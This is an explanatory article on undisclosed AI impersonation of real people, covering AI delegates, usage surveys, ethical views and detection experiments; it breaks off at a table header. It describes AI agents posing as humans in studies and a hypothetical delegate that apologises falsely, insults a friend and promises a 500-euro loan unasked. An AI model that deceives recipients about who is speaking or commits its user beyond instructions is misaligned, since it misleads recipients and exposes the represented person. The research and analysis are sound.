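# Undisclosed AI impersonation of real people: how recipients form false impressions and what harms follow

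## What it means for an AI to speak as a real person in secret

Undisclosed AI impersonation occurs when an AI system writes or speaks as a particular real person and the recipient believes they are communicating with that person. The AI may answer a text from the person's phone number, sign an e-mail with their name, or talk on a call in their voice. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write such messages in seconds, and by 2026 consumer software could also send them from a user's private accounts.

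An AI communicates in the name of a real person, the represented person, and the recipient believes the messages come from that person. The AI is an AI delegate if the represented person set it up to do this. The recipient often already knows the represented person and will deal with them again, so a kind sentence, an insult or a promise from the AI changes how the recipient sees someone who may not know the message exists. This attribution of the AI's words, tone or commitments to the represented person is called impression transfer. People disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with it, and part of the disagreement is factual: whether recipients notice, what they conclude about the person, what damage follows and whether telling recipients about the AI helps.

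### From suggested replies to delegates

The usual starting point is the definition in *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020). The term refers to "mediated communication between people" in which software acts for one of them by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" in pursuit of that person's communicative or interpersonal goals. This covers both a spelling corrector and a program that conducts a whole conversation. The paper distinguishes such cases along several dimensions: how much the AI changes, which medium it works in, what it optimises for (such as seeming trustworthy or funny), whether it serves the sender or the receiver, and how much autonomy it has, meaning how far it can act on messages without the sender's supervision.

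In 2020 most products gave the AI very little autonomy. Gmail's "smart replies" offered a few short answers, and the user picked one, changed it or ignored them all. Hancock and colleagues compared the user to a principal, who delegates authority, and the AI to an agent, who acts on it, and they noted that the user kept most of the control. They expected later systems to send automated birthday wishes and run dating conversations. They also observed that senders commonly did not disclose the AI's involvement, and that recipients presumably thought the senders had written the messages themselves.

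Earlier researchers of communication by computer assumed that a message expresses what its sender wanted to convey, and that the receiver understands it that way. A smart reply fits this assumption slightly less well, because the sender chose the words but did not write them. The assumption fails if the sender never saw the message.

By 2024 researchers were designing for that case. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AI Delegates with a Dual Focus*, used "AI delegate" for a system that can fully represent its user to other people, with little or no human presence. Their examples include attending a meeting when the user has a scheduling conflict, and reading and answering e-mail. Shang, Cutrell and Marshall (2026), in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, described a shift from tools that worked *for* people to agents that people expect to communicate *as* them. A user whose tool rewrites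 a message to sound more empathetic is still the communicator, but a delegate takes over that role.

### Who agreed to it, and who read it

Impersonation is authorised when the represented person set it up or agreed to it, and unauthorised when someone else uses an AI to pose as that person without their consent, as fraudsters do with cloned voices. The recipient holds the same false belief either way, but the represented person is a party to the deception if they authorised it and a victim of it, along with the recipient, if they did not.

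Messages also differ in how much the represented person reviewed them before they were sent. An edited message is an AI draft that the person changed, an approved message is one they read and left unchanged, and an autonomous message is one the AI sent without their review.

Authorising a delegate does little to establish that a person approves of any particular message it sends. Someone can willingly switch a delegate on and be appalled a week later by what it sent. In borderline cases, the approval is partial or weak. A person who tells the delegate to accept Friday's invitation, and never looks at the wording, has approved the commitment but not the tone. Someone who taps "send" after barely looking at a message has approved it only weakly.

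A small experiment with voice calls shows that supervising an agent has a drawback. In *Conversational Agents on Your Behalf*, Cheng, Shirado and Kasahara (2025) had 18 pairs of people discuss fictional student profiles by voice call while one member of each pair also did arithmetic. An agent could talk for that person by playing back segments of their recorded speech, including "hmm" and "uh-huh". In one condition there was no agent. In another, the agent ran the conversation alone, and its user could neither follow nor interrupt. In a third, the user could listen, read a live transcript and interrupt at any time. The other partner learned about the agent only after the session.

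Users did better at arithmetic when the agent handled the conversation unsupervised, although the loss of control made them uneasy. The advantage shrank when they could supervise, because they felt they had to follow the conversation closely to check that the agent's answers matched what they would have said. Eighteen pairs doing arithmetic is weak evidence about everyday life, but the trade-off probably applies to text too, because reading every message uses up much of the time that a delegate is meant to save. That gives busy users a reason to stop reading.

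### What falls outside

A bot that poses as an invented person, for example through a fake dating profile, deceives whoever replies to it but does not impersonate a real person. Hancock and colleagues drew a similar boundary when they excluded conversations with assistants such as Siri and Alexa from AI-mediated communication, because these assistants represent no other individual. They included a political candidate's use of a bot to talk with many voters. This use becomes undisclosed impersonation if the voters think they have reached the candidate.

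The definition also excludes companion and role-play chatbots, as long as users know they are talking to an AI. Rainie (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed American adults who use chatbots for amusement, personal advice, company when lonely or romantic chat. These users may become attached to the software, but they opened the app themselves. A fan who knowingly chats with an AI version of a celebrity also falls outside the definition.

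An AI delegate that introduces itself as a delegate deceives nobody about who is speaking. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* describes a free AI agent program of the same name that became popular in early 2026. The article's author named the agent "Cy", gave it a "sharp and efficient" manner, and asked it to make a phone call, which it began with "Hello, this is Cy." People also use the program to send e-mail, and whether a recipient forms a false belief depends on whose name is on the message and what the recipient has heard about the arrangement.

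### How a delegate gets a voice and an account

To pass for someone, an AI needs a model of how that person communicates. The simplest is a short written description, which the software adds to the AI's instructions. According to Shang and colleagues, this tends to produce text that differs only superficially from one person to the next. Developers can instead fine-tune a language model, or train it further, on one person's writing. This takes a lot of data and computing for each person, and the person cannot inspect the result.

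Shang and colleagues tried a middle way with 20 employees of one large organisation. Each exported 90 days of meeting transcripts, group chats and direct messages. A language model searched this material for passages that displayed each trait in a standard questionnaire on communication style, such as talkativeness, humour or conciseness. It then used those passages to rate the employee from 1 to 5 on 92 statements, such as "I like to talk a lot." The software turned the ratings into a description of the employee's style, supported by short excerpts, and this guided the AI's replies.

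The employees then judged replies to ten invented workplace situations without knowing how the AI had produced each one. They ranked the reply built from their past messages first in 42.5% of cases, a generic reply that used no personal information first in 32.5%, and a reply built from their own questionnaire answers first in 25.0%. Only the past messages improved on the generic reply, and the gain was modest. On a five-point scale of fit, replies built from past messages averaged 3.33 and generic ones 3.09. The employees were also judging imitations of themselves, and a friend or colleague who received such a reply might be easier or harder to satisfy.

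The model erred towards overrating desirable traits, scoring people 1.69 points higher on preciseness than they scored themselves. Some of that gap may come from people being hard on themselves, since participants moved at least part of the way towards the model's view in about 18% of the trait reviews after seeing the evidence. Even so, a delegate built like this is liable to write as if its user had more of these desirable traits than they do.

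To write a convincing reply, a delegate needs facts about the person's life as well as their style. Zhang and colleagues built a system with four components. One assesses the situation and the relationship between the two parties. Another determines how much private information to reveal, and when. A third retrieves the relevant facts from a store that the rest of the system cannot access directly, and the last writes the reply. In some conversations, the system is designed to volunteer personal details on its user's behalf, because people build closeness that way.

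An agent gets access to accounts through permissions that the user grants. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, which many owners leave on day and night, and remembers earlier work and preferences. Scientific American quotes the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, who pointed out that such agents have to read files and use credentials to do their job. Chatbot makers now offer similar access. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* describes a plug-in that connects ChatGPT's Mac app to the user's Apple Messages. Brittiney V's newsletter post *ChatGPT Can Now Read Your Entire Message History* (2026) dates the plug-in's launch to 20 August 2026 and adds that it can search past conversations, draft replies and send them through the Messages app.

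An AI connected to a person's messaging account has a sample of their writing and a channel that their friends already trust. It never has to claim to be that person, because its messages appear under their name in an existing thread, below the messages the two friends have already exchanged.

### How common it is

Many Americans write with AI, but far fewer seem to let it write whole messages that they send unedited. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April poll of 1,082 US adult citizens, found that 20% had used AI to write an e-mail to someone, while 52% had not and would not consider it. Among people who use AI to write, 22% had it produce entire documents or messages that they edited before sending, and 14% sent entire ones without editing. Only about four in ten respondents used AI for writing, so the 14% is roughly 6% of adults. That 6% includes people who had AI write documents, and may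 include people who read the text carefully and changed nothing, so it doesn't measure how many let AI write messages autonomously.

Reported use of AI in private messaging is also low. In February 2026 YouGov asked 2,442 US adults about the AI features built into messaging apps. In the previous month, 13% said they had used them to draft a message from scratch, 13% to rewrite or edit one, and 8% to generate suggested replies, while 67% had used none. The question did not cover text copied from a separate chatbot.

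Some surveys report higher numbers, mostly because of their wording and samples. The trade publication PYMNTS reported for March 2026 that 30.1% used AI to draft texts or e-mails, but only among consumers who had already used AI for some personal task. Verasight's *At home, people mostly use AI for writing and recommendations* (2025) put the share of US adults who use AI to write or edit personal messages, e-mails or social media posts at 45%. Only one in ten of its respondents reported no personal use of AI. In YouGov's April poll, taken most of a year later, 31% said they never used AI tools, so the 45% is hard to accept as a figure for the whole population.

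In a June 2026 YouGov poll of 1,126 US adult citizens, 28% said they definitely or probably would let AI handle their calls and messages, and reply for them, without human oversight. In a pilot survey of 70 people by Zhang and colleagues, acceptance of AI delegates was lowest for intimate and personal relationships and higher for social and professional ones. In the June poll, 9% had already hidden from a partner or family member how much they use AI, as had 28% of those who use it several times a day.

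None of these polls measured how many people have an AI send personal messages that they never read. The evidence is anecdotal and includes reports of agents texting parents and friends. ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026) describes an artist's public box for anonymous AI confessions, where one note read, "I had ChatGPT date my boyfriend. Every text." Nobody can verify the note or tell from it whether its author read the texts before they were sent.

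### Ana, Ben and the 500 euros

An invented case makes the distinctions easier to apply. Ana has set up a delegate, given it her old messages to learn from and connected it to her messaging account. She has asked it to keep up with her friends while she is busy. She has missed the birthday of her friend Ben, who has also sent her his business plan. The delegate writes to him:

> Ben, I'm so sorry I missed your birthday. I've felt awful about it all week, and you deserved better from me. I went through your business plan. The numbers don't add up. Start again. I'll lend you 500 euros.

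Ana has read none of it. Ben believes that she wrote every line.

| Part of the message | Words | Tone | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The birthday | Ana is sorry and has felt awful all week | Warm | None |
| The business plan | Ana has gone through it, and the numbers don't add up | Curt | None |
| The loan | Ana will lend Ben money | Plain | 500 euros |

The words are what the message states, and they can be true or false of Ana. She may not have thought about the birthday at all, for example. Ben may infer from the tone how much she cares about him or how highly she rates his judgement. The commitment is what Ben can now expect her to do. Ana might stand by one of these and reject another. She could share the low opinion of the plan but be ashamed of how it was expressed, or be glad of the apology but unable to spare 500 euros.

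This is authorised impersonation by autonomous message. If Ana had read the text and pressed "send", it would have been an approved message. If a stranger had got into her account and had an AI send the text from it, the impersonation would have been unauthorised, but Ben would have read the same text in all three cases.

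## Three views of what is wrong with it, if anything

People can disagree about who, if anyone, has a complaint about the message to Ben. Perhaps nobody does, because Ana got help with her correspondence, as people always have. Perhaps Ben does, because he drew conclusions about Ana from sentences she had neither written nor read. Or perhaps Ana has a problem of her own, because she must now answer for an insult and a promise that software produced in her name. The last two views are compatible, and several of the writers below hold both.

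### A delegate as ordinary help

Secretaries draft letters, speechwriters write for politicians, and card companies print verses about love and grief for strangers to sign. A defender of hidden delegates can say that an AI writing in Ana's name is a cheap version of the same thing, available to people who could never afford a secretary. On this view, she has no obligation to tell Ben how she keeps up with her messages.

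Many people who argue this way use AI themselves. In *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, Wang and Luppi (2026) gathered 131 public posts, videos and articles about AI in romantic communication, and found that people most often described the AI as a translator for feelings they couldn't put into words. One Reddit user, whose post the researchers lightly paraphrased, was sorry but couldn't find a way to say it "that didn't come off as defensive".

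Building on such accounts, Wang and Luppi distinguish "feeling labor", the inner work of having an emotion, from "articulation labor", the work of putting it into language that a partner can take in. Nobody can feel sorry on Ana's behalf, but someone else can find words for her regret, and friends have long helped each other write difficult texts. An AI offers this help to people who have no friend to ask or who never learned to talk about feelings. If sincerity depends on having the feeling rather than on writing the sentence, Ana can sincerely send a sentence that an AI wrote.

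The case is strongest for people who find writing hard. According to ABC News, even Scott Claessens, a researcher who has documented how harshly people judge AI users, thinks AI could be warranted for people with dyslexia or for partners who don't share a native language. An anxious person may not apologize at all without AI to draft the apology.

Some recipients welcome the help too. In interviews for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), most participants took another person's use of AI as a sign of effort. One woman almost cried when she learned that her mother had asked an AI how to communicate with her. A few participants disagreed, and one called it "taking a shortcut". All the participants had used AI for such advice themselves, so they were a sympathetic group. Asking for advice, as the mother did, is also very different from letting software answer her daughter.

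*Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous* (Givi, Kirk and Hass, 2026) describes five experiments in which hundreds of people imagined sending heartfelt messages to loved ones. Participants felt guiltier about passing off an AI's text as their own than about writing the message themselves. They felt just as guilty about having a friend secretly write it. They felt no guilt about a card with a printed verse, because everyone understands that the buyer only chose it. The researchers attribute the guilt to the difference between who wrote the message and who appears to have written it.

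This partly supports defenders of delegates, since people don't seem to object to machines in particular. But defenders can no longer use the greeting card, their most innocent example, because nobody hides where its verse came from. Their remaining example is the secret human ghostwriter, whom people already felt bad about using. The participants were only imagining these situations, and a sender's guilt doesn't prove that a recipient has suffered. The guilt was also weaker when the recipient was only an acquaintance, which may be why few people object to secretaries in business.

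One could defend the comparison by saying that a practice can be open even if no single message discloses it. Voters know that speechwriters exist, so a politician doesn't have to announce one before each speech. Likewise, if everyone assumed that a text from a busy friend might be automatic, Ana would deceive nobody by keeping quiet. That may happen, but people have yet to adopt this convention, and Ben still assumes he is talking to Ana.

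Approval is a harder problem for the comparison. A politician reads the speech aloud, an executive signs the letter, and a card buyer reads the verse before paying for it, so each adopts the words as their own. Ana never saw the message sent in her name. The comparison suits messages the sender has approved, but it fits autonomous ones like hers badly.

Defenders can reply that she approved the message in advance by giving her delegate standing instructions. An assistant who knows to decline every Friday meeting doesn't ask each time, and the refusals are still the employer's. The law also lets one person decide for another. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022), an analysis of AI built to act like a particular person, mentions proxies and powers of attorney as offline precedents.

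This reply works better for some parts of the message than for others. If Ana had told her delegate to lend friends up to 500 euros, she would be the one making the loan, even if she never saw the text offering it. It is less clear that she authorized the curt tone, because "keep up with my friends" hardly covers "Start again." The reply fails for the apology, because no advance instruction can make it true that Ana has felt awful all week or has gone through a business plan. A good human secretary would ask her before writing either. Someone acting under a power of attorney also normally tells the other side so, and Ana's delegate did not.

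A defender could claim only that hidden delegates are harmless for messages that reveal nothing about the sender's thoughts or feelings. That seems right for moving a dentist's appointment, but it doesn't cover most of the reasons friends write to each other.

### The recipient as the person wronged

If Ana would have apologised anyway, it isn't obvious what Ben loses by getting the apology from software. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024) offer an answer in *Undermining Mental Proof*. People can't observe each other's thoughts, and words alone are poor evidence of them when the speaker has a reason to lie. Reputation, norms and punishment keep many people honest. Where these are weak, people rely on what Wojtowicz and DeDeo call mental proofs, which are observable actions that certify unobservable facts about the performer's mind.

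Some mental proofs work by costly signalling. Suppose that a thoughtful apology takes an hour of attention, and measure the value of being forgiven in the same unit. To a friend who cares about the relationship, forgiveness is worth three hours, and to one who barely cares it is worth ten minutes. Only the friend who cares will bother to write, so the recipient can infer from the apology that its writer cares. The inference holds as long as

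*b*(indifferent) < *c* < *b*(caring),

where *c* is the cost of writing and *b* is what forgiveness is worth to each kind of friend. If an AI cuts the cost to one minute, it falls below both values. The indifferent friend now apologises as well, and the apology no longer tells the two apart.

A signal can also depend on a task taking some people less effort than others. Someone who finds mathematics easy can show it by doing something that others would find too laborious. An AI that makes the task equally easy for everyone destroys this signal, but one that halves everyone's effort leaves observers a smaller difference to judge by.

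Other mental proofs work as proofs of knowledge, an idea from cryptography. A person can show that they know something by doing what would be almost impossible without knowing it. Everyone who has the knowledge can pass a sound test, and almost nobody who lacks it can. An apology is such a test because the writer needs an accurate picture of the injured person's side to acknowledge in detail what happened, recognise the harm and admit that it broke a norm. Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue that a sincere apology must show both understanding and effort. An apology therefore fails if it is heartfelt but addresses the wrong thing, or if it is accurate but looks hastily written.

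Ana's delegate passes both tests for her. Writing the message took none of her attention, and the delegate could find the birthday in her old messages. Ben concludes from the message that she has thought about him and understands why he was hurt, but it isn't evidence of either.

If Ana really is sorry, though, Ben believes something true for a false reason. Most people would mind this less than if she felt nothing, and they would probably be right. But Ben cannot tell the two cases apart, so he will rely on the apology equally in both, for example when deciding whether to trust Ana with something important.

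The damage may also spread to people who have never met either of them. Wojtowicz and DeDeo point out that fake opinions online persuade observers only while they don't know how easily anyone can produce them. Once people know, they start to discount sincere statements as well. The same reasoning applies to apologies. Someone may spend an evening writing a letter, and the recipient may still suspect that a program wrote it. In one example from their paper, a caller to a crisis hotline concludes "I am truly alone" after suspecting that the volunteer has fed the call into a language model.

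Wang and Luppi describe a further loss, which concerns who is in the conversation. They call a couple with a hidden AI a "covert triad", because only one partner knows about the third party. They draw on the sociologist Georg Simmel, who thought that intimacy depends on what two people show only to each other. Wang and Luppi don't count a spelling corrector as a third party, but they do count an AI that interprets the partner and proposes what to say and why. Ana's delegate clearly qualifies, and it also read the business plan that Ben had meant for her.

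They searched for phrases such as "boyfriend using AI to text me", which favoured covert and contested cases, and they make no claim about how common covert triads are. Only 26 of their 131 items came from receiving partners. The concept describes what secrecy changes, but not how often anyone minds.

### Counterfeit people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a much broader argument in a 2023 essay for The Atlantic, which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes at length. AI lets anyone make "counterfeit people" who pass for real ones online, and Dennett wanted to outlaw both making them and passing them along. He thought they would do enormous damage to trust even if people learned to expose them. He also feared that whoever controlled these systems would exploit people's attention and anxieties until democratic consent meant little. His remedies included a watermark like the pattern that protects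 banknotes, devices that warn users when they detect it, and "horrific penalties" for removing it.

Most of Dennett's argument concerns artificial people in general. As the philosopher John Danaher notes on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, simulations of real people are only one example of what Dennett was attacking. The part about mass political manipulation has little to do with a case like a missed birthday. The point about trust does apply, because every undisclosed delegate that people discover gives them a reason to doubt the next message from a friend.

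The comparison with money fits less well. No bank will honour a forged banknote, but Ana exists and may honour the loan. Her delegate is closer to a blank cheque that she signed and someone else filled in. Ben may get his 500 euros, but he wrongly believes that Ana decided to offer them.

A commenter on Daily Nous objected that Dennett had undercut himself. Dennett attributes beliefs to a system when doing so helps to predict it, and it can be useful to treat a chatbot that way. Others replied that he had never equated having beliefs with being a person. This dispute doesn't affect undisclosed impersonation, because the AI isn't Ana, whether or not it has beliefs or is a person.

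The neuroscientist Anil Seth took up Dennett's case in *Creating Fake People is a Terrible Idea*, an October 2026 Nautilus essay about Griffin, a new AI product whose makers say people on a video call cannot tell it from a human. Seth could not think of any situation in which that would be defensible. Like Dennett, he is mainly worried about artificial people in general, and about scams and the loss of trust online.

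However, one of Seth's examples is about real people. In 2018 he heard a company propose recording long interviews with Holocaust survivors, so that pupils could ask questions and see the matching clip. He liked that idea, but he objected when the company proposed that AI generate an answer in the survivor's likeness whenever no clip fitted the question. Nobody could know, he said, whether the survivor would have given that answer. Only the recorded answers came from a person, and an approved message differs from an autonomous one in the same way.

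His blanket rule is probably too strong. Someone who has lost their voice might type sentences and have a clone of that voice speak them, and a listener might not notice that the voice is cloned. That seems harmless to the listener, because the speaker chose every word.

Defenders of ordinary help can also object to the idea of mental proof itself, because writing is an unfair test of caring. Writing an apology takes far more effort for a dyslexic person than for a novelist, who may care less. Wojtowicz and DeDeo concede part of this. They say signalling can be wasteful and can disadvantage some people, so losing a signal may sometimes be an improvement. They also say that mental proofs matter most between people who have not yet built up trust. Ben would need such proof less, since he has years of other evidence about Ana.

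They answer both points. An apology follows an injury, so even old friends exchange it when trust is low. Easily generated text can also hurt the disadvantaged. They describe a student in a developing country, without recognised credentials, whose thoughtful e-mail might once have persuaded a busy professional to help. Such an e-mail is no longer persuasive when anyone can generate one as good, while students at well-known institutions still have other ways to prove themselves. A person who needs help with writing can also use it and say so, which makes the unfairness of the test a good argument for getting help but a much weaker one for hiding it.

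### What people say they accept

If nearly everyone regarded secret AI use as normal, Ben would have little reason to expect anything else. Surveys show mild disapproval, though its strength depends on how researchers ask. In *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*, Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023) showed a representative sample of 477 people in the UK examples of AI tools that alter text, voice or video. Each person rated how acceptable it was to use the tools openly and secretly. On a scale from 1 to 5, open use averaged 3.41 and secret use 2.72.

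In a second survey, of 765 people in the US, each participant saw either only open tools or only secret ones. The gap nearly vanished, with open use averaging 56.87 out of 100 and secret use 53.62, a difference small enough to be chance. People seem to care about secrecy when a question draws their attention to it and hardly think about it otherwise. Even the lower ratings were near the middle of their scales, so neither sample condemned secret use.

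The Americans also expected other people to use such tools far more than they would themselves (71 points to 40). Their own likely use closely followed what they found acceptable, but they expected others to be much less scrupulous. People who assume that everyone else is cheating may start to suspect honest messages or feel free to cheat too.

The research appeared recently in the British Journal of Psychology, according to *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026), but the answers are more than three years old. Newer evidence gives no sign that familiarity has made people comfortable. Danielle Hass, one of the researchers behind the guilt experiments, told ABC News in November 2026 that earlier experience with AI did not lessen participants' guilt. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*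 summarises research by Claessens and colleagues, which found that people thought less of those who used AI for personal messages, even when those users were honest about it. The interviews in *From Content to Strategy* were favourable, but they concerned advice on communicating.

Sarah Newman of Harvard's metaLAB, also quoted by ABC News, expects norms to emerge. Until then, she suggests that anyone tempted to have AI write their wedding vows ask whether they would be comfortable telling their partner. This is a sensible test for an approved message, but Ana can't apply it to a text she doesn't know about. She could still ask herself whether she would be comfortable telling Ben about the delegate.

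None of this settles how people would judge her, because Givi and colleagues asked about messages that people would sign as their own, and Purcell and colleagues asked about tools that alter what a person is already communicating. People would probably be no more forgiving of a message that its supposed author had never seen, but this is a guess.

### The represented person as the one exposed

The remaining view starts with Ana's interests. McIlroy-Young and colleagues define a mimetic model as an algorithm trained on a specific person's data to predict and simulate that person's behaviour in new situations. They distinguish the target, whom the model imitates, from the creator who builds it, the operator who uses it and the interactor who deals with it. If a stranger builds and operates a model of Ana without asking, her complaint is obvious. If she sets it up herself, worries about her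 privacy and consent shrink, and other questions become more pressing, such as how the model affects her reputation and what she is liable for if it harms someone.

Better imitation can increase the danger. McIlroy-Young and colleagues reason that people treat a poor imitation as a caricature and blame its blunders on the software, but trust an imitation that is usually right and read its mistakes as facts about the person. Their reasoning is partly about audiences who know they are watching a model, such as an AI version of a dead chess champion playing a match. Ben doesn't know he is dealing with a model, so he can't blame the software. The better Ana's delegate has learned her style, the surer he will be that "Start again" is her opinion of his work.

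Even a fictional portrayal can lead people to attribute words to a real person who never said them. Obituaries of Mark Felt, the secret source in the Watergate scandal, credited him with the line "Follow the money". McIlroy-Young and colleagues point out that only the character based on him said it, in the film *All the President's Men*.

A flattering imitation also misrepresents the person. Someone could set a delegate to be more polite than they are, and McIlroy-Young and colleagues ask whether that is any more deceptive than following advice on how to write polite e-mails. One difference is that a person who follows the advice has to be polite while writing the e-mail. The overrating of desirable traits that Shang and colleagues measured could produce a flattering imitation without anyone intending it.

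In a study announced in UBC Computer Science's *AI cloning* (2023), Patrick Yung Kang Lee, Ning Ma, Ig-Jae Kim and Dongwook Yoon used eight imagined scenarios to ask 20 people how they would feel about having such a double. The Conversation's *AI clones made from user data pose uncanny risks* reports that participants feared a clone might exploit or displace their identity, which the researchers call "doppelgänger-phobia". They also worried that they might lose their individuality, and that someone they knew who talked to the clone might get a false picture of them or become too attached to the copy.

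In *Social Media Clones*, Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 social media users about eight possible uses of a clone, such as reacting to friends' posts or turning down invitations. They then built clones of six of these users, who each supplied 100 of their messages and recruited three friends. Each friend chatted for five minutes with what they knew was a clone of the person who had invited them.

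The clone's potential owners worried about losing track of their audiences. People speak differently to a childhood friend and to a colleague they met last week, and a clone trained on banter with the friend might use it with the colleague. Many owners wanted to supervise the clone directly for this reason. Shang and colleagues similarly found that employees reviewing profiles of their own communication style considered both whether a profile was accurate and which version of themselves they wanted an agent to present.

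The person being impersonated may also lose control over private facts. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (Lucas et al., 2025) hypothesizes that people would share less through an agent that finds, writes and sends information by itself than they would in person. This is plausible, since the sender cannot stop halfway through a sentence and reconsider.

Some of Liu and colleagues' participants expected a clone to change how they behaved. They thought they would feel pressure to match the clone's manner if their friends got used to it, and one wondered whether they would still be themselves or would be "trying to be like" the clone. Several friends said they would be displeased if someone kept up a friendship through a clone, because only one side would be making an effort.

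The most worrying finding is that owners may never hear about the mistakes they intend to put right. All the owners said they would take responsibility for a clone's mistakes and sort them out directly with the person affected, but friends said they would usually let a mistake pass unless it was serious and the relationship was close. One clone named *The Room*, a popular choice online, as the worst film its owner had seen. The friend knew the owner had never watched it, but a newer acquaintance might have believed the answer. These are small studies in which people mostly predicted their own reactions, so they are good evidence of what people fear but not much evidence of how often it happens.

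The obvious objection is that Ana chose this, and adults may take risks with their own reputations. A person who hires a careless secretary has a problem, but nobody has wronged them. On this argument, it would be odd to count Ana among the victims of her own deception.

The objection is often right about the word "wronged", and "exposed" is usually more accurate. But although Ana chose to have a delegate, she did not choose this message and had no realistic chance to foresee it. Participants in Liu and colleagues' study divided the blame similarly, between themselves for using a clone and the developers for building one that misbehaved. Ana's reputation suffers equally whoever is to blame, but the company has wronged her if it told her that its product would only handle scheduling and the product then offered Ben a loan. If the company warned her clearly and she switched the delegate on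 anyway, she is mostly to blame.

### Facts that would move the argument

Evidence cannot settle the whole disagreement. Someone who thinks that deceiving Ben is wrong in itself won't change their mind on learning that he never found out and came to no harm. But each view relies on some claims that research can support or undermine.

The harm depends partly on what recipients attribute to the person being impersonated. If Ben cares only about the practical content of a message sent in Ana's name and barely notices its wording, the AI delegate's tone does Ana little harm, and the delegate is fairly comparable to a secretary. If he reads warmth or contempt into a few words and remembers it, the impersonation could do more harm to both of them.

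Another view concerns harm. Defenders of ordinary AI help can point to apologies that people would otherwise never have sent. Critics need cases in which friendships, finances or reputations suffered, and they need to show that the AI's hidden role was the cause, since people also send terrible messages without AI.

The views also differ on what disclosure would achieve. Telling Ben about the delegate would remove the deception, but it would not restore the mental proof, because he would still have no evidence that Ana had given him any thought. Disclosure might protect Ana from blame for the delegate's tone, or it might give Ben a new reason to think badly of her.

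All of this depends on whether recipients can tell when an AI is writing as a friend. If they reliably could, few would be deceived for long. If they can't, Ben has no way to protect himself, and Ana will not learn from him what her delegate has been saying.

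## Do recipients notice that an AI is speaking?

Ben could detect the impersonation by noticing that the birthday message sounds like a machine or that it doesn't sound like Ana. A text can sound human but unlike Ana, who may never have told anyone "you deserved better from me." It can also sound like a chatbot without revealing the delegate, because Ben may suppose that Ana asked an AI to help with the wording and then read the result. Most experiments test whether people can tell an AI from a human, and they usually involve strangers. Only a few test whether people can tell an AI from someone they know.

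### Telling an AI from a human

The experiments closest to Ben's situation are those in which nobody expects an AI. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put 786 people into live text chats in groups of three. The groups worked on a survival-ranking exercise, an ethical dilemma or a creative writing task. Some groups were entirely human, and others included one or two AI agents posing as ordinary teammates. Afterwards, each participant classified both teammates as human, AI or "not sure", giving 1,572 judgments.

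Participants labelled 31.7% of the AI teammates as AI. This is the hit rate, and it means little by itself, because somebody who calls everyone an AI will catch every AI. It has to be compared with the false alarm rate, the share of human teammates whom participants labelled as AI, which was 27.6%. A standard measure of sensitivity, *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"), combines the two:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate).

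Here *z* turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. The hit rate sits at −0.476 and the false alarm rate at −0.595, so

*d′* = −0.476 − (−0.595) ≈ 0.12.

Pure guessing gives a *d′* of 0, and a person who correctly identifies 69% of AIs but mistakes 31% of humans for AIs scores about 1. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.007 to 0.257, so the participants may have been guessing, and at best they did slightly better. About one answer in six was "not sure", but excluding those answers still leaves *d′* at about 0.12.

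Yan and colleagues also looked for a minority of participants who were good at detecting AI and found none. People who knew more about AI did no better, and neither age nor education made a difference. These findings are limited because each participant judged only two teammates, which is too few to distinguish skill from luck.

When people explained why they suspected a teammate was an AI, they mentioned fast replies, repetition, scripted phrasing and disagreement. They were less likely to suspect teammates who took longer to answer or wrote conversationally, although a conversational style was one of the strongest signs of an AI. The AI agents also used a more varied vocabulary, a more positive tone and fewer function words, such as "the" and "of".

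People had failed to identify the AI, but a classifier that used such measurements picked it out 95.3% of the time in groups of two humans and one AI, where guessing would be right a third of the time. Removing reply speed from its inputs made no real difference. The classifier had learned from labelled examples whether each cue pointed to a human or an AI, and it could count words across a whole conversation. Participants got no feedback that might have corrected a wrong hunch, and people don't count words like "the" and "of" while chatting. The classifier also had an easier job than a general detector would, because the researchers trained and tested it on the same kind of AI agent. A different model, or one imitating Ana's old messages, might show different cues.

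Participants could not tell whether a teammate was a person, but an AI's manner still affected how much they trusted it. The researchers had instructed some agents to be supportive and others to be contrarian. On a 7-point scale, participants gave the supportive agents an average of 5.57 for trust and the contrarian ones 4.87. That gap is almost three times as large as the one between human teammates (5.47) and AI teammates (5.22) overall.

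### Telling an imitation from a friend

Yan's participants had never met their teammates, whereas Ben has years of messages from Ana to compare with the new one. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this situation, the Personal Imitation Game, in which a machine tries to pass for one particular person. It adapts Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. Language models have become good at Turing's version. In one experiment the paper cites, judges took GPT-4.5, playing a persona, for the human in 73% of games.

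An interrogator chats with two players, X and Y. One is the target, who writes as usual, and the other is an impersonator pretending to be the target. After at most ten minutes, the interrogator has to say which is which. A single question about last year's birthday present could expose the impersonator, so the researchers gave each round a topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and warned players against unrelated personal questions.

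Ten groups of three friends first played the game without an AI. Interrogators found the real target in 17 of 30 rounds. Those who chose wrongly still rated their confidence at 72 out of 100 on average.

The researchers then built an AI version of the paper's lead author. They gave it 434,085 messages from about ten years of his conversations, his personality test results, a description of his writing habits and a 2,400-word autobiography. Before each reply, the system searched the messages for 50 relevant passages and passed them, with the rest of the material, to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The system then waited and "typed" at a human speed.

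Twenty of the author's friends and colleagues played in pairs, believing that every player was human. In the first round, the AI took the author's place, one participant tried to impersonate him, and the other guessed which of them was the author. The second round used only human players to keep up the pretence. In the last round, each participant separately chose between the real author and the AI.

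| Players the interrogator chose between | Rounds | Choice | 95% confidence interval |
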